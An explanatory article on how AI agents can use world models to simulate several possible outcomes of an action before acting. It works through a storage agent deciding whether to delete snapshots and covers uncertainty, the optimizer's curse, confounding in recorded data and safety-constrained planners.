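# Simulating several possible outcomes before an AI agent acts

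## What simulating the consequences of an action involves

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by acting on its surroundings, such as by clicking through websites, editing files, running commands or steering a robot. Most current agents are built around a large language model, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) observes that many of them remain largely reactive. They produce the next action from what is in front of them, without separately working out what it would lead to. Simulation adds a step before the agent acts, in which a predictive model takes the current situation and the proposed action and describes what would follow. The agent, or a separate checking program, uses this description to decide whether to go ahead.

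Simulating outcomes first is most useful when an action can't be undone. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single shopping site has many actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as submitting an order. An agent that works by trial and error can go back from a wrong page but can't reverse a purchase. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of agents that repeatedly buy a non-refundable flight ticket.

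Suppose an agent manages a company's storage and has been told to free some space. It finds a set of old snapshots, which are copies of a disk from a past date. It could delete them immediately (action A). Or it could keep them in cold storage, which is cheap but slow to read, for 30 days before deleting them, so that anyone who needs them can get them back (action B).

### States, actions and trajectories

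The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For the storage agent, it includes which snapshots exist, which programs still read them, and whether the records in the snapshots exist anywhere else. The agent seldom sees the whole state. It sees an observation, such as a directory listing with names, sizes and dates, and has to infer the rest. An action is anything the agent can do that may change the state.

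A world model predicts how the environment will change, given its present state and an action. A rollout is one run of the world model, and the sequence of states and events it produces is called a trajectory, or a future. The horizon is how far the simulation reaches after the action, in steps or in time. With a horizon of one hour, a rollout of the deletion ends long before the month-end accounts job could fail. Any rollout longer than one step also needs a continuation policy, which is an assumption about how the agent will behave after the simulated action.

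With these terms the basic object is short to write. Let s₀ be the present state, a the action under consideration and, for a horizon of three steps, τ = (s₁, s₂, s₃) a trajectory. A full simulation assigns a probability to every trajectory:

p(τ | s₀, a)

This reads as "the probability of trajectory τ, given that the world is now in state s₀ and the agent does a", for some fixed continuation policy. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, use nearly the same expression, except that they spell out the whole sequence of actions and allow for constraints that the trajectory must respect. If each state depends only on the state and action just before it, the probability of a trajectory is a product of one-step predictions:

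p(τ | s₀, a₀, a₁, a₂) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂)

A model that predicts only one step at a time can generate long trajectories by using each output as the next input, so a mistake in an early step affects every later one.

A real system has far too many possible trajectories for anyone to write out the full distribution. Developers instead sample rollouts or group trajectories into the few outcomes that matter for the decision. A job that fails on Tuesday and a job that fails at the end of the month are different trajectories, but for the storage agent both can count as "a job fails and staff restore it". Grouped this way, the agent's two actions might have the following outcomes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

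| Action | Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the snapshots now | Nothing depended on them | 0.90 | +10 |
| A: delete the snapshots now | A job fails and staff restore it | 0.08 | −20 |
| A: delete the snapshots now | The only copy of some records disappears | 0.02 | −1,000 |
| B: move them to cold storage for 30 days first | Nothing goes wrong | 0.90 | +6 |
| B: move them to cold storage for 30 days first | A recoverable problem occurs | 0.10 | −5 |

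The world model supplies the probabilities but not the values, which express how much the owner of the storage gains or loses. A forecaster could predict perfectly without knowing anything about those values. Chu and colleagues separate probabilities from values in their formalism, and mention that a weather emulator can be a good world model with no planner attached. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which simulation extends to planning once somebody couples the predictions to an explicit objective.

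### Several actions, several futures, several models

Diagrams of an agent's planning usually show a tree, and a fork in the tree can represent different things. It may separate candidate actions, like A and B, in which case the agent chooses the branch. It may separate possible outcomes of one action, like the three listed under A, in which case the world determines the branch. Or it may separate models of the world. Two models trained on different data can give different probabilities that action A will lose the records.

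Similar systems differ in how many outcomes they simulate for each action. The agent that Chae and colleagues built samples several candidate actions and predicts one next observation for each, so it has no estimate of how else an action might turn out. Gu and colleagues illustrate their system with three candidate actions on a shopping site and one simulated trajectory for each, but add that in practice the system simulates several trajectories per action to cover a wider range of outcomes. Both systems use a single world model, so even several trajectories for the same action share that model's errors.

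The last point depends on a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Outcome randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) is the variation that would remain even if the model of the world were correct. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) is ignorance about which model of the world is correct. Someone whose die may be loaded, and who does not know towards which face, faces both kinds. A few hundred throws would give good evidence of whether the die is loaded, but they would not make the next throw of a fair die any easier to predict.

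Chu and colleagues describe digital environments as largely deterministic, though with heavy branching through error codes, permission checks and edge cases. An agent can still be uncertain about what will happen in them because it does not see the whole state. For example, whether the payroll system reads the old snapshots is already settled before the agent acts, but the agent does not know the answer. Much of the 0.08 and the 0.02 in the table may therefore reflect missing knowledge that checking the access logs would supply, rather than chance. The table alone does not show how much comes from each, and estimating this usually takes an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained models that answer the same question.

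### From proposal to observation

Simulation is one stage in a cycle, which runs in this order:

1. Propose: the agent lists candidate actions, here A and B.
2. Simulate: the world model produces one or more trajectories for each candidate.
3. Evaluate: a scoring rule puts a value on each trajectory.
4. Decide: the agent picks a candidate, asks a person, or drops the plan.
5. Act: the agent carries out the chosen action in the real environment.
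6. Observe: the agent reads the real result, and the next round starts from there.

Control engineers have long used a version of this cycle, called model predictive control. Gu and colleagues adapted it to websites in a system called WebDreamer. A language model proposes several actions for the current page and discards those not worth simulating. For each remaining action, a language model briefly describes what would change on the page. To look further ahead, the system generates a plausible next action from that description and continues from there, which is a very simple continuation policy. A language model then grades each trajectory as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages the grades over several trajectories and gradings. It executes the action with the highest average in the browser. In the shopping example, the options were opening "Office Products",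 opening "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Opening "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8.

An agent can simulate an action or carry it out, so the software has to track which it is doing. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) includes this distinction in its formal definition of an agent, which outputs an action and a destination at every turn. An action sent to the world model returns a predicted state and leaves the environment unchanged, while an action sent to the environment takes real effect. Both kinds of result go into one running record, with the simulated ones entered as hypothetical observations.

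A world model can also be separate from the agent's own planning. Li and colleagues distinguish between using it as a simulator and using it as a verifier. With a simulator, the agent uses the predicted futures to choose an action. With a verifier, the agent first chooses an action in the ordinary way, then the world model predicts the consequences so that a judge can accept the action, replace it or send it back for revision. A guardrail needs the verifier arrangement because it is a component that checks a proposed action before execution and can allow, hold or block it.

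How much simulation helps depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Chae and colleagues tested making forecasts and using them separately, on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They first asked language models to pick the right action out of ten. GPT-4o did so 53 percent of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73 percent of the time when the researchers also supplied the page that each action would lead to. They then gave four models a page and an action and asked which of two pages would come next. The models averaged 54.75 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are no guide to current systems, but the results show that a model can make good use of a correct forecast that it could not have produced.

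### Origins, and the surveys of 2026

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and can try out alternatives on it, much as an engineer works out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge first. From 1990 onwards, Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on neural networks that learn such models, and Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) renewed interest in that work with *World Models*, which used video games. Their network took a compressed picture of the screen and the player's action, and returned a probability distribution over the next compressed picture instead of a single prediction, because many complex environments are stochastic. They trained one controller entirely inside the model's simulation of a scene from the game Doom in which the player has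 to dodge fireballs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller then worked in the real game without further training. In 2024, language models began to be used as simulators for web agents, with written descriptions of pages in place of compressed pictures. One such agent, WebDreamer, running on GPT-4o, completed 37 percent of a sample of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26 percent for a reactive agent.

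By 2026, "world model" could mean a video generator, a robot's physics predictor or a chatbot that plays a customer, and several surveys tried to clarify the term. Chu and colleagues, in a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, sort systems by what they can do. An L1 Predictor forecasts one step, an L2 Simulator joins steps into trajectories good enough to base a decision on, and an L3 Evolver revises its own model when evidence contradicts it. Multi-step simulation before an action belongs at L2, for which they set three conditions: rollouts stay usable over the whole horizon, a change in the action changes the trajectory in a sensible direction, and the trajectory obeys the rules of its domain, whether physical, digital, social or scientific. For the storage agent, this would mean that a snapshot deleted in step one does not reappear in step three, that deleting and archiving lead to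 different futures, and that no rollout succeeds by using a restore command the storage system does not have.

Li and colleagues cover only models that express their predictions as text. They sort the simulators among these by depth, from looking ahead one or a few steps to searching a deep tree of possibilities. Chu and colleagues list WebDreamer at L2 and credit it with coherence over long horizons, but Li and colleagues classify it as a one-step method. The one-step classification fits the evidence better, since Gu and colleagues, who built WebDreamer, found that a one-step horizon worked best and used it in their main experiments. An L2 listing therefore doesn't guarantee that a system's long rollouts are worth acting on.

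World models also differ in what they return. For Chu and colleagues, an L2 query returns a distribution over trajectories, and *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark for world models, takes into account both the accuracy and the diversity of simulated futures. Li and colleagues define a text world model as a function from a state and an action to one successor state, though they note that textual environments rarely have a single right successor.

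## Why a single forecast misleads an agent

A world model that predicts only one next state has to reduce many possible futures to one. Depending on its training, it may return an average of those futures or something close to the likeliest one. An agent comparing several actions then acts on whichever forecast looks best. Averaging the futures, predicting the likeliest one, and choosing the best-looking forecast can each lead the agent to a bad choice, for different reasons.

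### The average of two futures

Many networks that predict the next state learn by squared error. Training adjusts the network until the squared distance between its predictions and what really happened is as small as possible on average. Suppose that one and the same situation leads to outcome y_L half the time and to y_R the other half, as in a coin toss. If the network must return a single number ŷ, its average penalty is

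R(ŷ) = ½(y_L − ŷ)² + ½(y_R − ŷ)²

The derivative of this penalty is 2ŷ − y_L − y_R, which equals zero at

ŷ = ½(y_L + y_R)

If a network is trained to minimize squared error and two outcomes are equally likely, its best prediction is their midpoint, which never occurs. With outcomes of −1 and +1, always predicting +1 is exactly right half the time but gives an average squared error of 2, while always predicting 0 is never right but gives an error of 1. More data or a larger network won't change this, because the midpoint still minimizes the training error. With more than two outcomes, or with unequal odds, the best prediction is the mean of all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

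If a cart coming towards a warehouse robot will pass on the robot's left or right, the average forecast puts the cart in the middle. The robot then steers to one side, where the cart may well be. In the snapshot example, if deletion destroys a set of old records with probability 0.02 and otherwise leaves all of them readable elsewhere, a network trained to minimize squared error predicts that 98 percent of the records will stay readable. That 2 percent loss happens in none of the possible futures, because the records are either all readable or all destroyed.

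The coin-toss derivation appears in an appendix to Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, which also covers absolute error, where the penalty is the plain distance. For a fair coin, every value between the two outcomes then has the same penalty, so the midpoint is still among the best answers. (If one outcome is likelier, absolute error settles on that one.)

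Besides giving a mathematical argument and a drawing in the appendix, Porcher and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated box where a red square and a blue ball bounce off the walls. At each collision, the object either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability. The possible futures multiply with every collision, but a computer can still list them all. The researchers gave several models 16 frames of video and asked for the next 16. One measure, precision error, is the distance from a model's prediction to the nearest possible future. A network trained to return one future scored 15.7, while their own model scored 4.35. Their model uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a sample, so different noise gives a different future. Reading the objects' positions from the true future frames gave an error of 1.01, which is about as low as the measure goes.

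They also measured the distance from each possible future to the nearest prediction. The single forecast scored 18.8 against 4.28, but it was bound to do badly because one prediction can't be close to many different futures. The precision error is more informative, because a single forecast could have done well on it by matching any one valid future.

Random sampling does not guarantee an improvement of this size. An earlier generative model, which the researchers rebuilt for comparison, had a precision error of 14.5, hardly better than the single forecast. They also report gains on real driving video, but they scored each model by the best of several samples, which favors any model that can produce varied samples. Their model takes only past video as input, not actions, so an agent could not yet use it to compare actions.

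Language models mostly avoid this kind of averaging because they learn to assign probabilities to the next word. A model that gives some probability to a page showing "order placed" and some to "card declined" doesn't return a blend of the two. If it writes only one description, it will usually describe a likely outcome.

### The likeliest future

A forecast of the most likely outcome at least describes something that can happen, but it leaves out every other outcome, including the rare one that may matter most. In the snapshot example, the most likely result of both actions is that nothing goes wrong. An agent with one forecast for each action compares +10 for deleting now with +6 for archiving first, and deletes. To include the other outcomes, the agent can calculate each action's expected value by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

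| Action | Value of the likeliest outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete the snapshots now | +10 | 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × (−20) + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −12.6 |
| B: move them to cold storage for 30 days first | +6 | 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × (−5) = 4.9 |

A scores 4 points higher than B when each is judged by its most likely future, but B scores 17.5 points higher by expected value. Almost all of this shift comes from one branch with a probability of 2 percent, which contributes −20 to A's total. For A to match B, the probability of losing the records would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.27 percent, or one deletion in 374 (assuming the removed probability goes to the harmless outcome). A simulator could correctly predict the results of nine deletions out of ten and still lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

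A model can also fail to predict an event that was rare in its training data. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, used a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained a model on 12,000 random steps, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. At the moment of pickup, the model should have returned 1 for "the agent is carrying the key", but it returned 0.19. The simulation treated anything below 0.5 as a no, so the door stayed shut in every rollout and the agent never reached the goal. The model's average error did not reveal the problem, because it was in the same range as that of models with which the same planner succeeded 97 percent of the time. A planner that treated 0.19 as a probability would have found the door open in some of its rollouts.

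### The best-looking future

An agent that simulates four actions and takes the one with the highest score will tend to overrate its choice, even if every forecast is right on average. Let all four actions have the same true value μ. The simulator's estimate for each is

V = μ + ε

where the errors ε are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. No single estimate leans high or low. But the agent keeps only the highest, and this estimate equals μ plus the largest of four errors. All four errors are negative only one time in sixteen, so in the other fifteen the agent expects more than the action is worth.

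The size of the overestimate follows from the distribution of the largest error. The largest of n errors is below a value v only if all n are, so if each error has probability F(v) of being below v, the largest has probability F(v)ⁿ. For four normal errors with standard deviation σ, the largest averages about 1.03σ.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the paper's figures. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two equal options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Considering more actions therefore makes the forecast for the chosen one less trustworthy, though each extra action adds less to the overestimate than the one before.

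A short proof, which Ben-Haim also gives, shows that the overestimate doesn't depend on equal options or on normal errors. Call the chosen action c and the truly best action b, with true values μ_c and μ_b. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second holds because the agent chose c for its higher estimate. If the estimates are right on average, the last term averages zero, so the first term averages at least zero.

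The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the agent then picks the best one more often. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they originally gave an overestimate of 0.22. They corrected this to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after finding an error in their simulation. When the true values lie two standard deviations apart, the agent picks the best option 92 percent of the time but still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.21.

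*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that an overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If four actions are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing any of them. Overestimates do harm when the agent compares them with a value it knows accurately, such as the value of doing nothing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods by which agents learn from rewards, gives the example of an agent that can stop with a reward of 0 or move on to a state with many possible actions. Each of those actions loses 0.1 on average, but the results vary a lot at random. Some of the agent's estimates will be positive by luck, so it may move on when it should stop.

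Unequal errors are also dangerous, because choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts least accurately. Suppose one action is worth 5 and another is worth 0. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the agent picks the worse action about once in 5,000 decisions. If the standard deviation for the worse action is 10, the agent picks it 31 percent of the time. Destructive actions may well have such large errors, since there are few recorded examples from which a model could learn their effects.

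### What more rollouts can and cannot correct

Running each action several times and averaging the scores seems the natural remedy. It works for the part of the error that differs from one rollout to the next. The average of R rollouts of an action is

V = μ + b + (average of R random deviations)

where b is the model's own error about that action. The standard deviation of the last term falls with the square root of R, but b appears in every rollout and stays the same however many the agent runs. Suppose that single rollouts scatter with a standard deviation of 20, and that b varies between actions with a standard deviation of 5. With four equally good actions and one rollout each, the agent overrates its choice by about 21 points. A hundred rollouts of each action bring this down to about 5.5, and no number of rollouts brings it below about 5.2.

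In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested a video model that predicts how a robot's push will move a block. They found that running more simulations did not make up for training data that rarely showed anything but the robot's usual action. They scored the planner by regret, where 0 is the best available action and 1 is a random one. When 5 percent of the training clips showed something other than the usual action, going from 1 to 16 rollouts per action lowered regret from 0.17 to 0.12. When only 0.5 percent did, regret stayed above 0.68. Increasing the number of candidate actions from 16 to 128 lowered a standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30 with the 5 percent data, but regret went from 0.75 to 0.77 with the 0.5 percent data.

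A convincing picture did not help to identify a good forecast either. The 22 percent of decisions based on the sharpest videos, by a common measure of picture quality, had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

Even unlimited data doesn't remove the problem if the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the payoff rises steadily with a setting, then drops to zero at the very end of the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the drop begins at 0.98, a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited noiseless data, has a typical error of about 8 percent of the maximum payoff. An agent that uses this line to maximise its payoff chooses a setting of 1, where the predicted payoff is 99 percent of the maximum and the true payoff is zero.

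They also simulated a programme for placing refugees in cities, in which no placement rule could produce higher employment than random placement. When they used a fitted model to evaluate the rule that such a model had recommended, they estimated gains of around 60 percent. Fitting a second model on separate data doesn't fix this, because both models can share the same bias. An agent has the same problem when it chooses an action with a world model and then cites that model's forecast as evidence that the action is safe.

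Smith and Winkler note that errors common to all options make the overestimate smaller, but such errors can still lead an agent to choose the wrong action. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) describes how this can happen when a planner scores each action by how close its predicted result comes to a goal. If every prediction is off by the same amount in the same direction, the planner picks an action that is predicted to reach the goal but actually misses it by that amount. In an object-pushing task, this shared offset made up 43 to 79 percent of the model's error, depending on the object's shape.

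The search itself accounts for a varying share of the optimism. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a planner will systematically find and exploit its model's optimistic errors. However, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns that several planners predicted with the returns they received. All of the planners overestimated by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 at a planning horizon of ten steps. Following the model's gradients might lead a planner toward the model's errors, but the planner that did so did not overestimate more than one that samples. The paper attributes the shared overestimate to the way the value estimates were trained, which deliberately biases them upward.

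Besides allowing averaging, repeated rollouts show how much of the difference between forecasts is due to chance. *Second Thoughts* (2026) runs one fixed sequence of actions several times from the same state and compares the spread of the results with the spread across different sequences. If the two spreads are about equal, the sequence that looks best may only look that way by chance.

Smith and Winkler recommend a statistical correction that moves each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis, and moves noisier estimates further. If the prior expectation and the assumed size of the errors are right, the agent no longer overrates its choice on average. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities would come from, which is a fair objection for a new environment. In any case, a single forecast gives the agent no basis for judging the size of the error.

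### When one forecast is enough

A single forecast is sometimes enough. If an action has only one possible result and the model predicts it correctly, a second rollout repeats the first. The grid world of Wang and colleagues is deterministic in everything that affects the decision, and their planner ran the model once for each sequence of actions. With an accurate model, it reached the goal 97 percent of the time. It did equally well when the researchers added noise to irrelevant features, such as the position of a distracting object. Success fell to 37 percent when the total error was almost the same but most of the noise was in the positions of the agent and the key. A single forecast can therefore be good enough even when it is wrong about much of the world, as long as it is accurate about what the decision depends on.

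Many digital actions, such as creating an empty folder or listing its contents, nearly always have the expected result, so one forecast is enough. Deleting a snapshot is just as deterministic, but the agent needs several forecasts because it can't see the part of the state that determines the outcome.

A mistaken forecast also does little harm if the agent can correct it straight away. In model predictive control, the agent carries out only the first action of its plan before it plans again, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that this frequent feedback corrects the model's drift. Replanning doesn't help when that first action is irreversible.

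A stronger objection is that an agent may not need to predict states at all. A risk-neutral agent, one that maximizes only its average result over many decisions, needs just one accurate expected value per action to choose correctly. The game-playing program MuZero works on this principle. Its model learns to predict the quantities that the planner uses, such as the value of a position, and does not have to reproduce the whole state of the game.

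This is a good argument against unnecessary detail, but it doesn't justify using the average forecast. The expected value of the possible futures generally differs from the value of the average future. In the warehouse, the average future has the cart in the middle and the robot safe at the side, while the expected value of steering to the side includes a 50 percent chance of a collision. The two agree only when value changes in strict proportion to the predicted quantity. A model that returns a correct expected value must therefore have taken the separate outcomes into account, either during training or in its rollouts.

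### What an expected value leaves out

Suppose the storage agent finds another action, C, which has a 99.5 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 0.5 percent chance of destroying the only copy of the records, at −1,000. Its expected value is 4.95, slightly more than the 4.9 for archiving first (B), so a risk-neutral agent prefers C. If the owner's rule is that no action may carry more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent loss, C breaks the rule, while B is allowed because its worst outcome is recoverable. The agent cannot determine this from the expected values alone. To apply such a limit, or any measure based on the worst few percent of outcomes, it needs the probabilities of the separate outcomes.

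An expected value also lets many small gains offset a permanent loss. That may be reasonable for a company that can spread its losses over thousands of similar decisions. It is harder to defend when the loss is of records that nobody can replace, and an agent that took action C 200 times would have a 63 percent chance of destroying something at least once. The −1,000 is also a guess about how bad the loss would be. If the owner decides that −2,000 is more accurate, C's expected value falls to just below zero while B's stays the same. An agent that kept only the two expected values could not redo this calculation.

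The separate outcomes also show what to check before acting. From a value of −12.6 for deleting now, the agent can see that it should choose something else, but not why. The full table shows that deleting now could destroy the only copy of some records, which the agent can check by searching the other backups. If it finds a second copy of every record, it can rule out that outcome. The expected value of deleting now then rises to about 7.6, compared with about 5 for archiving first, and the agent can safely free the space that day.

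## Defining the action, the horizon and the other actors

In the snapshot example, deleting now carries a 2 percent chance of permanent loss. That figure is hard to interpret unless we know whether the simulation runs until tomorrow or the end of the quarter, whether the agent goes on to delete other files, and whether a colleague might remove a backup. The simulator returns a number whatever its developers assume about these things, and that number can be wrong for the decision even if the simulator works as they intended.

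### What the state has to contain

Developers can represent the state as named variables, text, video, or a latent state, which is a compressed list of numbers that a network has learned. Named variables suit an agent that changes database fields or settings, because each action alters specific variables and a safety rule can refer to them by name, but someone has to know in advance which variables matter.

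Text takes less preparation and can hold different kinds of records, such as logs and error messages. But a model that writes out the next state can write an impossible one. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, simulated board games with language models and counted a game as failed whenever the model produced an invalid position.

A latent state lets a network learn from camera images without anyone labelling the objects, but its numbers may not correspond to anything that an action or a safety rule refers to. Video keeps details that nobody thought to list, but even a realistic picture can make the important difference hard to see. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two traffic scenes that look much alike, except that in one a guardrail and a neighbouring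 vehicle leave the car no room to escape.

In their position paper, which has no experiments, Ma and colleagues propose a useful test of which possible futures to include. A future matters if including it changes the ranking of the actions, whether an action is acceptable, or how much evidence the agent needs before acting. The future in which deletion destroys the only copy passes this test, because leaving it out would rank deleting now above archiving. Ma and colleagues add that better-calibrated probabilities can't account for a hazard that the model has no way to represent.

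### The horizon, the continuation policy and the harms

The horizon has to be long enough for the harm to appear. Ni and colleagues also predicted prices on a betting market, and used a horizon of one hour because other traders had usually responded by then. For the storage agent, the relevant time is the time until something next tries to read the snapshots. The outcome table lists every problem under archiving as recoverable, which is true only if that attempt comes within the 30 days before the agent deletes the archive. A job that runs once a quarter has about a one-in-three chance of running in that period. If it runs later, it fails when the archive is already gone. A one-week simulation would miss this danger because it would end before the final deletion.

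Longer rollouts are less accurate, which is a reason to make the horizon only as long as needed to capture the harm. Ma and colleagues also warn that a series of acceptable decisions can add up to an unsafe result, and that a longer horizon alone doesn't solve this. An agent that removes one spare copy a week may pass every check and still leave the company with no spare copies. The state therefore needs to include what the agent has already done.

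The simplest continuation policy is for the agent to do nothing more. This makes it clear which effects come from the action, but if the action is archiving the snapshots, they would stay in cold storage forever and the simulation would never reach their deletion. Letting the agent's usual policy choose the later actions is more realistic, but a good result may then depend on repairs that the agent won't make in practice. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) compares two actions while keeping all later actions identical, so any difference between the two futures comes from the first action. A sign of a wrong continuation policy is that real runs match the simulation up to the agent's next action and then diverge from it.

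Developers also have to say which harms count. Ma and colleagues distinguish physical harms such as collisions, social ones such as broken norms, and operational ones such as delay or deadlock. They advise against combining these into one score, because two outcomes with the same score can have very different chances of recovery. Developers who call an outcome recoverable also need to explain who would repair the damage and with what. In the snapshot example, recovery is possible only if staff notice the failed job while another copy still exists.

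### Recorded actions and chosen actions

Most world models learn from records of what happened after people or programs acted. A model can estimate p(outcome | state, action) from these records, but an agent needs p(outcome | state, do(action)), where "do" means that the agent sets the action itself. *WhatIf* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, describes going from the first to the second as removing the influence of the policy that chose the recorded actions.

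A small example from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, shows why this matters. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from the expert's choices and results without seeing where the prize was. In these records, everyone who opens box 1 finds the prize, so

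P(prize | box 1) = 1

The same holds for box 2. An agent that picks a box blindly and relies on this model is certain of winning, whichever box it picks. To get the right answer, it has to average over the two possible positions of the prize, using their original probabilities:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The position of the prize is a confounder, a cause that influences both the recorded action and the outcome.

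Old deletion records could mislead the storage agent in the same way. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 sets of snapshots, of which 100 were still needed. Administrators asked around before deleting anything. They deleted 600 of the 900 unneeded sets and, by mistake, 2 of the 100 needed ones. The records don't mention what they learned by asking. Then

P(harm | deleted) = 2/602 ≈ 0.3 percent

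P(harm | do(delete)) = 100/1,000 = 10 percent

The agent hasn't asked anyone, so the 10 percent figure applies. If one harmful deletion in five is permanent, as in the outcome table, the expected value of deleting now would be about +9.2 with the 0.3 percent figure, instead of −12.6.

More records of the same kind would only make the 0.3 percent estimate more precise. Testing the model on records held back from training would also seem to confirm the estimate, because the same careful administrators produced those records. Resani and Shi note that prediction error doesn't reveal when a model has attributed an effect to the wrong variable.

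The two probabilities agree if the model's input includes the confounder, as Ortega and colleagues show for the boxes. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the general conditions. No hidden factor may influence both the choice of action and the outcome, and the records must cover every action the agent is considering in every situation where it might take that action. The first condition can fail when an operator perceives something that the records omit. The company could fix that by recording what the administrators learned, but it would still have only two examples of deleting something that was needed.

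Poor coverage can also make a model ignore the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that if the recorded policy nearly always takes the same action in a given situation, a model can fit the data by predicting what usually happens next, whatever action it receives. Developers can test for this by giving the model the same state with different actions and checking whether the predictions differ.

A simulator that can restore a saved state allows a stricter check. Resani and Shi run the simulator twice from the same state with identical random events, once with the action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The difference between the runs is the effect of the action. A model they trained to predict this difference had 13.5 percent less error in predicting physical effects than a model trained on the same runs as ordinary examples.

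After an accident, people may also ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on that occasion. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that records alone can't answer this. Suppose one action gives a random number U between 0 and 1, and the other gives either U again or 1 − U. In both cases, each action has the same distribution of results. But if the first action gave 0.9, the other would have given 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. An agent that chooses using the probabilities of each action's results doesn't need to know which case is true, but an accident investigator does.

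### A planner that handles actions correctly

Even without confounding, a model can handle actions badly. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested how this affects safety, using a planner that works as follows:

1. For each candidate action, the model predicts the next state, then two more states on the assumption that the agent does nothing further.
2. The planner discards the candidate if any of the three states breaks a safety limit.
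3. If no candidate is left, the planner defers.
4. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the highest predicted value, with a bonus for reaching the goal.

Many learned models treat an action as one more input, so they must learn from data that setting a variable to 0.8 makes it 0.8. Madapathi's "do-wrapper" supplies this knowledge from outside the model, and the designer only needs to know which variables an action sets. The wrapper takes the model's prediction for a step with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and has the model continue from the corrected state. For a deletion, this would mean predicting tomorrow's storage as if the agent had done nothing, marking the snapshots as gone, and simulating the following days from there.

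In Madapathi's test systems, the wrapper is exact because an action affects other variables only from the next step onwards. A simulation with a one-step horizon would therefore show the changed variable but none of its effects.

Madapathi used seven artificial systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. In each system, a random network of cause and effect linked the variables. The models trained on 10,000 steps from each system. At about half of these steps, Madapathi set one randomly chosen variable to a random value, so no hidden factor influenced the actions. The safety limit applied to the variable with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner had to follow effects through the network. Each system had 300 test episodes with six candidate actions per episode, and in a quarter of the episodes no candidate was safe.

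The score rescales each planner's violation rate so that a planner that knows the true equations scores 0 and one that assumes actions change nothing scores 1. In one system, these two planners broke the limit in 3.7 and 37.7 percent of episodes, respectively, so a planner that broke it in 7.6 percent scores (7.6 − 3.7) / (37.7 − 3.7) = 0.11. The table gives average scores for actions that set one variable.

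| Model used by the planner | 10 variables | 10 variables, do-wrapper | 20 variables | 20 variables, do-wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model, observed variables | 0.25 | same | 0.41 | same |
| Causal model, latent variables | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Small Transformer | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

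The causal model has a separate small network for each variable and learns which other variables influence it. When it worked on the observed variables, it already handled actions as the wrapper does, and it had the best scores. In the smaller systems, its lead over the best competitor was within the noise, and it was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. Its lead was clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. It scored 0.18 on these, compared with 0.28 for the best competitor (lower is better). The wrapper improved every other model and is easy to add if you know what an action sets.

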